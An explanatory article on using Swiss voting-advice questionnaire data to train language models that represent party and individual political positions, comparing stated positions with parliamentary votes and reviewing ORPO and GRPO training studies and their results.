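# Stated and Enacted Political Positions as Training Data for Pluralistic AI Alignment

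## What stated and enacted positions are, and why AI training uses the stated ones

A stated political position is the answer a person, party or model gives when asked about a policy. An enacted position is what they do when making a decision, such as a parliamentary vote. Some developers who want language models to represent many political viewpoints train them on stated positions, because election questionnaires provide many of them. Whether such a model also represents what parties and politicians do depends on how closely their votes match their answers.

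A question about nuclear power shows the difference between stated and enacted positions. Before the Swiss federal elections of October 2023, the website smartvote asked candidates: "Should the construction of new nuclear power plants in Switzerland be allowed again?" Candidates could tick No, Rather no, Rather yes or Yes, and add a comment. The smartvote profile page *Daniel Sommer* contains a clear stated position from a candidate of the Evangelical People's Party, who wrote: "Too expensive, takes far too long to implement". He added that new plants would go against the will of the people and that waste disposal was still unsettled.

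Almost three years later, on 18 June 2026, parliament backed a government proposal to allow the construction of new nuclear power stations, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026) explains that this was a counter-proposal to a popular initiative against blackouts. The government rejects the initiative but wanted to change the nuclear energy law so that the authorities can license new plants again. Voters will make the final decision on 28 February 2027. Sommer did not win a seat, so he had no vote in parliament on the counter-proposal. But a member of parliament who ticked No in 2023 and voted for the counter-proposal in 2026 would have a stated position that conflicts with their enacted one.

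Researchers can check for such disagreements where parliament holds a roll-call vote, which records each member's choice by name. They match a member's answer on the questionnaire with that member's later vote on the same matter. The congruence rate is the share of these pairs in which the vote agrees with the answer. If a member voted as declared in eight of ten pairs, the rate is 80 percent. Political scientists have calculated this rate for Swiss members of parliament.

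Matching questionnaire answers to votes takes judgment. A questionnaire offers four answers and a vote offers yes, no or abstention, so someone has to decide whether "Rather no" followed by a yes vote is a broken declaration or a mild change of mind. Parliaments also often vote on procedure. La Télé's *Chambres fédérales divisées sur le contre‑projet nucléaire* (2026) reports that the National Council, the larger chamber, first voted to send the nuclear proposal back to the government because it wanted clarity on the finances. The Council of States refused the next day, by 28 votes to 16, but a second referral by the National Council would have been final. A member who rejects nuclear power outright could have voted for referral, and so could a member who likes nuclear power but wanted to see the bill first. That vote would record the same enacted position for both, even though they would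 have answered the questionnaire differently.

An enacted position can also reflect the party line, the position that the majority of a party's parliamentary group takes in a given vote. The counter-proposal narrowly passed the National Council, and SRF's *AKW-Showdown im Nationalrat* reports that one member, Daniel Sormanni, afterwards made accusations against his own group, that of the Swiss People's Party (SVP). Bulleri, in *Nationalrat kippt bei AKW-Debatte*, attributes the outcome in part to SVP pressure on him. smartvote's *Daniel Sormanni* shows that he had faced the same nuclear question in 2023, when he stood for a different party, the Geneva Citizens' Movement. A vote under pressure reflects the group at least as much as the person, so a member's stated position may sometimes be more sincere than the enacted one.

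### How a voting advice application works

smartvote is a voting advice application: an online questionnaire, answered by candidates or parties and by voters, that shows voters who agrees with them. Garzia, Marschall and colleagues (2026), in *Voting Advice Applications*, trace such tools back to the 1980s, though they spread only with the internet. The Dutch Stemwijzer had 6,500 users in its first online edition of 1998 and over 9 million in 2023. Germans used the Wahl-O-Mat around 26 million times in the federal election of 2025 alone. A census in 2016 found voting advice applications in 43 countries; a newer one, of September 2025, found that more than 80 countries had seen at least one.

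According to smartvote's *Frequently asked questions*, parties, interest groups, citizens, the media and the project's own team can all suggest questions, but the suggestions aren't binding. The team selects questions in several rounds, settles the wording, writes explanations and runs a pre-test. It looks for topics that interest a wide audience and on which many candidates disagree. Anyone who later uses the answers as data should therefore expect few questions on matters that hardly anyone disputes, although parliaments vote on many of them.

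Candidates answer a few weeks before the election, and those who want to appear in the recommendations must answer every question. The 2023 National Council questionnaire had 75 questions (smartvote, *National Council elections 2023*), though voters could choose a 30-question version. Most questions use the four-step scale from No to Yes. A few use a seven-step scale for agreement with a general statement, such as that everyone benefits from a free market in the long term. Others ask whether the federal government should spend more or less in some area.

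The matching itself is simple. Each answer option gets a number between 0 and 100, as a method note by smartvote (2019) sets out. Under the current method, called the city block model, the program takes the distance between the voter's number and the candidate's number on each question, adds up the distances, and expresses the result as a percentage of the best possible match. With v for the voter's answer, c for the candidate's and w for the weight that the voter gives to question i, this comes to:

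match = 100 × (1 − Σ wᵢ |vᵢ − cᵢ| ÷ Σ 100 wᵢ)

The weight is 1 unless the voter raises it to 2 or lowers it to 0.5. If a voter and a candidate give the same answer to nine questions out of ten and opposite answers, Yes and No, to the tenth, their match is 90 percent. If the voter doubles the weight of the tenth question, the match falls to about 82 percent. Because similar but not identical answers earn partial credit, a 70 percent match does not mean that they gave the same answer to 70 percent of the questions. For a party list, the program first averages the answers of all the candidates on it.

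This procedure does not use parliamentary votes. It represents each candidate only by their 75 answers, whether they are a newcomer or an incumbent with a long voting record.

In 2023 over 4,900 candidates, about 85 percent of those standing, filled in the questionnaire, and around one in five voters used the site. Such coverage is unusual for political data. But the Swiss parliament has 246 seats, as Peter (2023) notes in *Online guidance for voters ahead of the federal elections*, so roughly nineteen in twenty of these candidates did not win one. Most of the answers will therefore never be tested by a parliamentary vote.

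### Pluralistic alignment and its three forms

AI developers usually make a language model helpful by collecting people's judgments about which of two answers is better and training the model towards the answers people prefer. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this method fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. On a question like nuclear power, most of the information is in the disagreement. Pluralistic alignment means training AI systems to represent or serve many differing values and viewpoints instead of one average. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with aligning every model to a "Silicon Valley default".

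Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If asked about new nuclear plants, such a model would present the arguments against them based on cost and waste and the argument for them based on security of supply, without choosing a side. Deciding how wide to make the window is difficult, and if it is too wide, the model gives fringe claims a false balance.

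A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular viewpoint when the user asks for it. Formally, the model receives a question x and an attribute a, and its response must faithfully reflect a. By this, Sorensen and colleagues mean that the response is "consistent with" the attribute or follows from it. Their examples of attributes include cultures, particular values and political schools of thought. Here, a user who asks for an Evangelical People's Party candidate's answer should get something close to what Sommer wrote.

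A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population gives it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this condition as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), meaning that the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, in the context of group g, should be close to the probability that humans in that group give it. If 40 percent of a party's candidates answer Yes to a question about nuclear plants, the model answering for that party should say yes about 40 percent of the time. This suits simulations and survey research but is less suited to giving advice, because people don't want the advice they get to depend on chance.

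Candidate data is most useful for the steerable form of pluralism. Each answer is labelled with the candidate's name and party, which a model needs to learn how people with different positions answer the same question. With some care, the data can also help with the Overton and distributional forms. The comments contain a fair share of the arguments that belong in an Overton window. The ticked boxes give a distribution of answers, but only among people who stood for office, who are not a sample of the public.

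On faithfulness, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that a model's responsiveness to a label does not establish that it represents the perspective behind the label. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which deals with models that make decisions on behalf of organisations, adds that the model should adopt the policy in question and not only mimic its surface outputs. Both requirements assume that we know what the perspective is. A political party has at least two records, its declarations and its votes, and Sorensen and colleagues' definition does not specify which of them a response has to be consistent with.

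### Why developers reach for declarations

AI training has used stated positions mostly because they are convenient. Candidates' answers are public and structured, since everyone answers the same questions on the same scales. There are few gaps because smartvote leaves incomplete questionnaires out of its recommendations. With 4,900 candidates and 75 questions, a single election produces roughly 350,000 answers. The data also comes with the labels that a steerable model needs, so nobody has to pay annotators to guess a text's political leaning.

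In the comments, politicians give reasons in ordinary language, which a table of votes does not contain. One example is on smartvote's page *Thomas de Courten*, about an SVP member who kept his seat in 2023. In his comment on more federal money for health insurance subsidies, he begins with "Nein" and argues that subsidies merely shift rising costs from people who pay premiums to people who pay taxes. He then lists what he would do instead, starting with a review of what compulsory insurance covers. Language models learn from text, so they can be trained on such explanations, and developers in Switzerland have trained one on some 100,000 comments of this sort.

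Roll-call votes are poorer training material than comments. They exist only for people who won seats and only for matters that reached the floor. Each vote records only a yes, a no or an abstention on a whole bill, while a comment can include conditions. Sommer wanted any lowering of the voting age to cover the right to vote but not the right to stand for election, and he supported teaching children with learning difficulties in regular classes provided that there were enough staff and room for exceptions. A member of parliament with such a view can't record those conditions in a vote. To turn a vote into a training example, someone has to work out what it was about and then put that into words, and they can make mistakes at either step.

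There are good reasons to start with declarations, but they limit what the model can be right about. The training signal is the data or reward that determines which outputs count as right during training. If it consists of questionnaire answers, an output is right when it resembles what candidates wrote. Suppose a party's candidates declare themselves against new nuclear plants and its parliamentary group later votes to permit them. A model that reproduces the declarations gives the party's stated position correctly but is wrong about how the party acts, because nothing during training pushed it towards the vote. An ordinary test won't reveal the error either if the developers use answers held back from the same questionnaires.

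How much this matters depends on the user's question. If someone asks how a party argues against nuclear power, the party's own words are a good source, even if its members later vote for a compromise. Someone who asks whether the party would vote to license a plant wants a prediction, and the answer may sound just as confident in both cases. It also matters how often parties vote differently from their stated positions. If they rarely do, statements are a convenient and adequate substitute for votes. If they often do, or if some parties do so more than others, a model could portray one party accurately and another too favorably without anyone intending it.

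"The party's position" can mean that of its delegates, its candidates or its members of parliament, and these groups may disagree. In November 2026, delegates of The Centre, one of the larger Swiss parties, recommended a no in the coming popular vote on nuclear plants, as Blick's *Le Centre dit non aux nouvelles centrales nucléaires en Suisse* (2026) reports. The party's candidates had answered the same question individually in 2023, and its members of parliament had voted on it in June 2026. A model trained on the 2023 comments has learned only from the candidates.

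## A language model trained on 100,000 comments by Swiss candidates

Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, trained a language model to answer policy questions as a given Swiss party would. They used about 100,000 comments that candidates for the national parliament had written on smartvote. ChatGPT did this badly. When asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities, it answered yes for all four governing parties, and gave the same answer, word for word, for the right-wing SVP and the centre-left Social Democrats (SP). When ChatGPT filled in the short smartvote questionnaire itself, seven of the twelve candidates whose answers were closest to its own belonged to the Green Liberals or their youth wing.

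This work compared ChatGPT 3.5 with versions of the small, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, an open model from Meta. These models are now old, so the ChatGPT scores are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. The comparison between two ways of training the same Llama model remains more relevant, and later projects use closely related methods.

### What the candidates wrote

The comments come from the elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023. They have 33 attributes, including the candidate's canton, age and favourite films, but the main experiments use only party and language. The training set has 92,986 comments on 203 questions, after the removal of comments with fewer than five words. The development and test sets have another 9,750 comments, on 14 questions that were new in 2023. About three quarters of the training comments are in German, 22 percent in French and 2 percent in Italian. The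 party with the most comments supplied 15,589, and the tenth on the list supplied 3,595.

Some comments are ambiguous without the answer that the candidate ticked. On a proposal to cut social welfare for large families and young adults, one candidate wrote: "I find it important to look at the individual persons/families concerned." That could accompany a yes or a no. Vamvas and Sennrich (2020) had the same problem when they built *X-stance*, an earlier dataset from smartvote. They filtered out a fifth of the comments, including very short ones and those that began with "but", and trained a classifier to predict from the question and the comment whether the candidate was for or against. It reached a macro-F1 of about 77 on questions seen in training and about 68 on new ones. Macro-F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 100 that counts each answer class equally, however rare. A current model would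 probably do better, but some comments don't contain enough information for any reader to infer the candidate's position.

In their main experiments, Stammbach and colleagues did not give the model the candidates' ticked answers, so it had to infer a party's stated position from the comments its candidates chose to write beneath those answers. In preliminary experiments on the data of Vamvas and Sennrich, they also tried a version that used pro and contra labels instead of parties.

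### From comments to training pairs

Each training example starts with a prompt that tells the model it is a helpful Swiss policy advisor who belongs to party P and replies in language L, then asks for its opinion on question Q. The values of P, L and Q come from the data. The preferred text is a comment on Q written in L by a candidate of party P, and the rejected text is a comment on the same question in the same language by a candidate of another party.

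One training pair could use the question of whether the state should provide more money for reducing health insurance premiums, with the party set to SVP and the language to German. The preferred text could be the SVP politician Thomas de Courten's comment against such subsidies. The rejected text could be this comment from the dataset, translated from German: "Yes, the state must invest massively more in combating rising poverty." Stammbach and colleagues print it without its author's party, so this example assumes that an SP candidate wrote it. In another pair, with the party set to SP, the two comments could switch roles. Neither comment is wrong in itself, so the model has to learn which one belongs to which party label.

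The training method is ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, which Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, had introduced the same year. Preference optimization means training on pairs of answers so that the model makes the preferred one likelier and the rejected one less likely. ORPO does this by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing, averaged over all the pairs:

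L = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

L_SFT = −log P(y_w | x)

L_OR = −log σ( log [ odds(y_w | x) ÷ odds(y_l | x) ] ), where odds(y | x) = P(y | x) ÷ (1 − P(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred comment (w for winner) and y_l is the rejected one (l for loser). P(y | x) is the per-token probability that the model gives to a comment, where a token is a word or part of a word. Log P is the average of the log probabilities of the comment's tokens, so a comment doesn't get a low probability merely because it is long.

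The term L_SFT is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. It is large when the model assigns the preferred comment a low probability, so reducing it trains the model to write like the candidates of party P. The term L_OR compares the two comments using the ratio of their odds. A comment's odds are the probability that the model produces it divided by the probability that it does not, so the ratio is higher when the model more strongly favours the preferred comment. The function σ maps the logarithm of this ratio to a number between 0 and 1, and the minus log turns that number into a penalty that shrinks as the ratio grows. The weight λ sets how much the comparison counts. Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters.

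As an invented example, suppose the prompt asks for the SVP, but at the start of training P is 0.20 for de Courten's comment and 0.25 for the SP comment. The odds are 0.25 and 0.33, and their ratio is 0.75. This gives L_SFT = 1.61 and L_OR = 0.85, and with λ = 0.1 a total loss of 1.69. Later in training, the probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.15. The ratio is then about 2.4, L_OR has fallen to 0.34 and the total loss to 1.24. The corrections from the comparison also shrink, because they are scaled by 1 ÷ (1 + ratio), which drops from 0.57 to 0.29, so the model learns most from the pairs it still gets wrong.

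Fine-tuning on the preferred comments alone would be simpler, but it can also make the rejected comments more likely. Hong and colleagues observed this effect when they trained a small model only on preferred answers, since the loss did not penalize the rejected ones. The effect would probably be worse with candidates' comments. Two politicians who disagree about premium subsidies still use the same vocabulary and terse style, so training a model to write like one of them also makes the other's comment more likely.

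The pairing rule also has a weakness, because it goes by party rather than position, and parties such as the SP and the Greens often want the same thing. If the program draws a Green comment in favour of subsidies as the rejected text for an SP prompt, training pushes the model away from a comment that most SP candidates would agree with. Stammbach and colleagues consider it an advantage that the loss drives similar texts with subtle differences further apart, but this may also make allied parties sound more different than they are.

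The researchers trained compressed copies of the Llama model by adjusting only a small set of added weights, which keeps the cost low. They also tried two older methods of preference training, but the resulting models "did not pass initial vibes tests".

### How close the answers came to the comments

The simplest measure is word overlap. For each question, the model's answers for different parties are compared in pairs, and the number of words found in both answers is divided by the number found in either. A score of 1 means identical vocabulary. The ORPO model averaged 0.24, roughly half the score of ChatGPT or the untrained Llama. Plain fine-tuning scored about 30 percent lower than ChatGPT. The trained model therefore does give different parties different answers, though these aren't necessarily the right ones. Part of the drop may also come from length, since short answers have little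 room to overlap. On the education question, the ORPO model wrote "The cantons are responsible for providing schools" for the Liberals (FDP) and "Promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution" for the SVP. The ORPO model's answers are also often slightly less nuanced than ChatGPT's.

The researchers measured how close the model's output was to human text using MAUVE, a score from Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*. A second language model turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style. A program then groups similar texts into clusters and compares how often human and machine texts fall into each one. The score is lower when the model writes things that people wouldn't or fails to write things that they would. It approaches 1 as the distributions of human and machine texts become the same.

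| Model | Development questions | Test questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3, untrained | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3, plain fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3, ORPO | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Much of the large gap between ChatGPT and the ORPO model is probably due to style. As Stammbach and colleagues note, an untrained model has not learned what a smartvote comment looks like. The difference between 0.38 and 0.64 is more informative, since both models were trained on the same comments and only one learned from the contrast between parties. But MAUVE compares whole collections of texts. A model that systematically swapped the SP's answers with the SVP's could still score well, because the collection as a whole would hardly change.

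That leaves human judgment as the only direct check on whether the answers matched each party's position. The researchers hired a Swiss political science graduate, who compared pairs of answers from different models alongside real comments and picked the better one, or marked both or neither as good. Answers from the ORPO model won about 60 percent of the time, and the other models did about equally well among themselves. The preference for ORPO was stronger when the graduate felt sure of the party's stance. To check the graduate's work, the researchers and the mayor of a Swiss city discussed 40 comparisons at length. Agreement between their judgments and the graduate's was only fair, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.69 when they stopped counting cases where one side saw a tie as errors. This is decent evidence that the method works, though it rests mostly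 on one person's judgment.

### A balanced overview from party answers

A model trained this way can also help a user who doesn't want any one party's view. In Stammbach and colleagues' procedure, a program asks the model for each party's answer to the question, then has GPT-4, a stronger general model, summarise the answers. In the terms of pluralistic alignment, the steerable model supplies the parts for an Overton-style answer, which covers the range of reasonable views.

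GPT-4 summarised the parties' answers to the education question twice, first using answers from ChatGPT and then using answers from the ORPO model. The first overview reported "a broad consensus among major political parties" in favour of state action and tutoring vouchers. No such consensus exists. GPT-4 had summarised ChatGPT's four answers accurately, but they all made the same mistake. The second overview mentioned parties that regard education as a fundamental right, others that leave schooling to the cantons, and some that consider present opportunities sufficient. It is plainly better, although a single question is only an illustration. It also refers only to "some parties" and "others", so a reader can't tell which party holds which view or check the summary.

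### What counted as accurate

Stammbach and colleagues conclude that their models give "more accurate political viewpoints", but they measure accuracy by resemblance to what candidates wrote or by difference between parties. Word overlap measures the difference between parties' answers, with no outside reference. MAUVE compares answers with the held-back comments. The human rater was asked to choose the answer that "most closely reflects the reference comments" and fits the rater's knowledge of the party's stance. No answers were compared with votes, although the rater's judgments may reflect a little information about enacted positions, since a political scientist surely knows some of a party's votes.

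Some candidates' comments could have been compared with their later votes in parliament. When the work appeared in November 2024, the parliaments elected in 2015 and 2019 had finished their terms, so members who had commented on smartvote had years of recorded votes. The overlap is also large for 2023. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), which uses smartvote answers to test models rather than train them, found questionnaires for 192 of the 200 members elected to the National Council that year.

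In their limitations section, Stammbach and colleagues don't discuss whether parties vote in line with their stated positions. They discuss the choice of models and training methods, the attributes left unused, the release of the data, and other sources that could be added. Those sources are newspaper and television interviews and party websites, which would only add more stated positions. In the ethics statement, they warn that their models make things up and shouldn't be used in commercial products, and that parties may have changed their stance since the comments were written between 2015 and 2023. The warning about changed stances is the most relevant, but it concerns the age of the data. A party that changes its stance may still vote in line with the new one, while a party's votes can contradict a position it has stated unchanged for ten years.

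Calling this an error in the experiment would be unfair, because its aim was to represent viewpoints, and candidates' own words are a reasonable standard for that.

### Later models trained on declarations

The need to train a model for this is less clear than it was in 2024. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) asked 39 models how German parties had answered the Wahl-O-Mat in four federal elections. GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1, which differ in generation and size, tied for first with 67.1 percent of 4,788 answers right, compared with 47.5 percent for always guessing "agree". Many of the 64 parties are tiny, though. In Sweden, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that six widely used chatbots captured party positions relatively well before the 2026 election, but their default answers drifted towards the largest party,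 the Social Democrats.

Stammbach and colleagues had asked for more research on voting advice, which is a harder task. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave the preferences of 6,022 German voters to Gemini 3 Flash, a recent Google model, and asked it to recommend a party to each. It picked the same party as a conventional matching formula, based on expert ratings of the parties, for just under 70 percent of the voters. But it recommended the right-wing AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and almost never recommended the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW. Current models can therefore match voters to parties fairly well without special training, but their recommendations are still skewed in ways that are hard to trace.

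Researchers have continued to train models on political declarations, and several now use manifestos instead of questionnaires. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos and turned them into questions that could be answered "agree" or "disagree". To make a model more left-wing, they marked agreement with the left-leaning statements and disagreement with the right-leaning ones as the preferred answers. They reversed these preferences to make a model more right-wing. They trained two small models this way with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method related to ORPO that needs a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.

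The tests used 239 statements from European voting advice applications in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Although all the training text was English, the models' opinions shifted in all five languages, mostly by similar amounts. The shift to the right was larger because both models had started out left of centre. The study tested only political opinions in two models, so it doesn't show what else the training changed. Still, it suggests a risk for a Swiss model. Only 2 percent of the comments in the training data of Stammbach and colleagues are Italian, and if opinions transfer between languages this easily, an answer in Italian may largely express what German-speaking candidates wrote. Like the Swiss project, the study used declared positions for both training and testing. It trained the models on manifestos and tested them on questionnaire statements.

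Other projects take a similar approach. *ParliaBench* (2025) evaluates models fine-tuned on speeches in the British parliament and scores, among other things, how well they match a party's language. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) also uses smartvote data, but the ticked answers rather than the comments, and is one of the attempts to model individual politicians.

One recent system, *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026), uses a real coalition agreement as well as parties' declarations. It has a separate model for each of the main Flemish parties, trained on that party's 2019 manifesto. A language model rewrote each promise as a first-person answer to a citizen's question, which became the preferred text, and wrote a rejected answer that was either non-committal or from an opposing ideology. The models for the three parties that went on to govern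 then negotiated a coalition agreement, and another language model compared it with the real one. Of the simulated provisions, 9.9 percent were in the real agreement, 35.9 percent were partly in it, and 54.2 percent were absent.

A coalition agreement is only a commitment to act, but it is closer to an act than a manifesto is. The low figure still doesn't show how faithful the parties were to their promises, because most of the absent provisions contained budgets, deadlines or institutions that the models had made up. Among the provisions that the grading model could trace to a party's manifesto and that had survived the simulated talks intact, 47.2 percent were missing from the real agreement. Some of these, too, may be errors of the simulation or of the grading, which no human expert checked, but others are presumably promises that the parties gave up when they had to govern together.

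## Models trained to answer as individual politicians

Members of the same party often disagree, but a model that knows only their party has to predict the same answer for all of them. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, therefore trained a separate model for each person and rewarded it when its answer to a policy question matched that person's. They hope for a democracy in which "digital twins vote on our behalf", where a digital twin is a model that is supposed to decide as one particular person would.

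They used three sets of questionnaire answers:

| Source | Who is modelled | Training questions | Test questions | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smartvote, 2023 | 18 Swiss candidates | 48 | 12 | yes, no |
| Wahl-O-Mat, 2021–2025 | 6 German parties | 646 to 760 per party | 30 | yes, neutral, no |
| American National Election Studies, 2020 | 21 US survey respondents | 67 | 12 | yes, neutral, no |

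The Swiss candidates come from the six largest parties, three from each. The researchers kept the 60 of smartvote's 75 questions that were about concrete policies, which fall into 12 topics. They held back one question per topic for the test, so on average a model had trained on four other answers about the same topic. The test for the German models was harder because its 30 questions came from a different questionnaire, written for the 2024 European election. The Americans are ordinary voters, three for each step on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative.

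The prompt tells the model that it is the digital twin of a Swiss, German or US voter, even when the person being modeled is a candidate, and asks it to reason and then answer. It doesn't describe the person, so the model can learn how one candidate differs from another only from the training answers.

### Rewarding the right answer

In the first of two training stages, the model is fine-tuned on examples that pair an argument with the person's actual answer. Questionnaires record few arguments, so for the Swiss and American data the researchers had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, write arguments for and against each proposal. A Swiss twin therefore learns a candidate's answers together with reasons the candidate never gave, although many candidates had written their own reasons in smartvote comments.

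The second stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it served to train a model on mathematics problems. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, eight in this case. A formula scores each of them:

R = 0.25 · R_format + 0.01 · R_length + 1 · R_correct

R_format is the number of correctly placed tags, out of four, that mark where the reasoning and the answer begin and end. R_length is minus the number of tokens by which the reasoning misses a target length. R_correct is 1 if the answer matches the person's own and 0 if it doesn't. Perfect formatting therefore counts as much as a matching answer, and reasoning that runs 100 tokens over the target subtracts the same amount.

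The program then compares each reward with the rest of the group. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards are spread out:

advantage = (R − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

An update to the model's weights makes every token in an answer a little more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

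In an invented example, a candidate answered No to new nuclear plants, the target length is 100 tokens, and the group has only four answers, all properly formatted. Their rewards average 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.51.

| Sampled answer | Length of reasoning | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 110 tokens | 1 − 0.10 + 1 = 1.90 | +1.07 |
| No | 120 tokens | 1 − 0.20 + 1 = 1.80 | +0.88 |
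| Yes | 100 tokens | 1 − 0 + 0 = 1.00 | −0.68 |
| Yes | 130 tokens | 1 − 0.30 + 0 = 0.70 | −1.27 |

The model moves towards the two No answers, and slightly more towards the concise one. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the sampled answers agree, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If only correctness counts, a single right answer among eight has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each right answer when half are right. But if all eight are wrong, they get the same correctness score, and the model can learn only from differences in format and length. A model that consistently gives the wrong answer is therefore not pushed towards the right one. This is probably one reason the first stage helps, since it shows the model the person's answer whether or not the model would have produced it.

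The formula doesn't check the reasoning. One model, trained on a left-wing Swiss politician, correctly answered No to the nuclear question, but argued that new power plants might undermine Switzerland's commitment to the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons. Berdoz and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would argue this way. In most cases the reasoning was on topic and fitted the answer, but it is still not a reliable account of why the politician holds the position.

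### How many answers the models got right

The table gives macro-F1 on the Swiss test questions for three base models. Random guessing scores 50.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Magistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with the person's other answers | 56.0 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
| ORPO | 43.5 | 23.9 | 23.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | 63.4 | 61.1 | 67.6 |
| GRPO only | 55.1 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 66.9 | 65.1 | 70.7 |

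The two stages together scored highest with every base model, though fine-tuning alone came within about four points. The best scores were 53.2 on the German data and 45.4 on the American data, compared with 33 for guessing.

The Swiss test is small, with 216 answers from 18 candidates on 12 questions each. The best model got 73.9 percent right and prompting the same model got 71.4 percent, a difference of about five answers. The researchers repeated each test eight times and report that most of the improvements are statistically significant, but the repetitions only measure how much a model's answers vary from run to run. A different set of 18 candidates or 12 questions could easily shift the scores by more than the few points separating the better methods.

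ORPO, which Stammbach and colleagues had used on candidates' comments, scored worse than guessing. With Llama, its accuracy was 59 percent but its macro-F1 was only 43.5, as one would expect if the model gave the same answer to most questions. The result is weak evidence about ORPO in general, because the settings came from Stammbach and colleagues' far larger project, and here ORPO had only 48 answers from one person to train on.

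Prompting may also be stronger than this comparison suggests. The prompting baseline follows Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), who in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* gave models an elected member's answers to 60 smartvote questions and had them predict, without further training, the same member's reaction to seven value statements, such as that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures. Llama 3.1 averaged 64 percent accuracy with 8 billion parameters, 84 percent with 70 billion and 89 percent with 405 billion, while always guessing the majority's answer gave 62 percent. Value statements may be easier to predict than concrete policies, so these figures don't compare directly with the Swiss results above. But Berdoz and colleagues put only the answers on the same topic into the prompt, about four per question, and their largest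 model had 24 billion parameters. A large current model with all 48 answers in its prompt would be a stronger baseline.

### Left, right and neutral

In the Swiss data, every training method modelled left-wing candidates, from the Social Democrats and the Greens, better than candidates from the centre and the right. The other two datasets show the same pattern more weakly. The most obvious explanation is that the base model leans left, as many studies have found language models do.

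To test this, the researchers inverted every Swiss candidate's answers to both the training and test questions, then trained Llama again. Inversion turns a right-wing profile into a roughly left-wing one. If the base model's leaning were the whole explanation, the inverted right-wing candidates should have become about as easy to learn as the original left-wing ones. They became easier to learn but didn't reach that level, while the inverted left-wing candidates became about as hard to learn as the original right-wing ones.

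The experiment therefore rules out the base model's leaning as the only cause, though the changes in both directions suggest that it contributes. Berdoz and colleagues infer that left-wing profiles may be intrinsically easier to model. Another explanation is that inverting an SVP politician's answers produces an unusual left-wing profile, because it also flips the answers that politicians of most parties share. This creates combinations of views that hardly anyone holds and that a language model has rarely seen. With six candidates and 72 test answers in each group, the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

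The trained models' answers also drifted towards the centre. The researchers used all the 2023 candidates' answers to place them on a map with a left-right axis and a conservative-liberal axis, then replaced each modelled candidate's 12 test answers with the model's predictions. Left-wing and centrist candidates moved to the right and became more conservative, and right-wing candidates moved to the left. Simple mistakes would produce much of this movement, because a candidate who gives the left-wing answer almost every time can only be misrepresented in one direction. The map understates the drift, because the rest of each candidate's answers are still their own.

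Neutral answers were the hardest to learn. Among the Americans, the model did worse on people who answered neutrally more often, and right-wing respondents gave neutral answers most often. Leaving out these answers raised Llama's accuracy from 59 to 71 percent, but a gap between left-wing and right-wing respondents remained. People choose a neutral answer for different reasons, including uncertainty and reluctance to commit, so there may be no single pattern to learn. Some neutral answers were also an artefact of the coding. For example, the survey asked how often women who demand equality are actually seeking special favors, and the researchers coded "about half the time" as Neutral. When they counted such answers as Yes instead, the average macro-F1 rose from 41 to 45.

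### Yes or no, and more of the same questionnaire

The Swiss results avoid the problem of neutral answers because smartvote's policy questions have no neutral option. But the researchers merged Yes with Rather yes, and No with Rather no, whereas smartvote scores the four answers separately, at 100, 75, 25 and 0, according to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026). After the merger, a candidate with firm views and one with mild views can have identical training data. This loss is tolerable in a model of opinions but matters more for predicting votes, because a politician who answered Rather yes is more likely to vote the other way later than one who answered Yes. A reward with partial credit for near misses would have kept the distinction.

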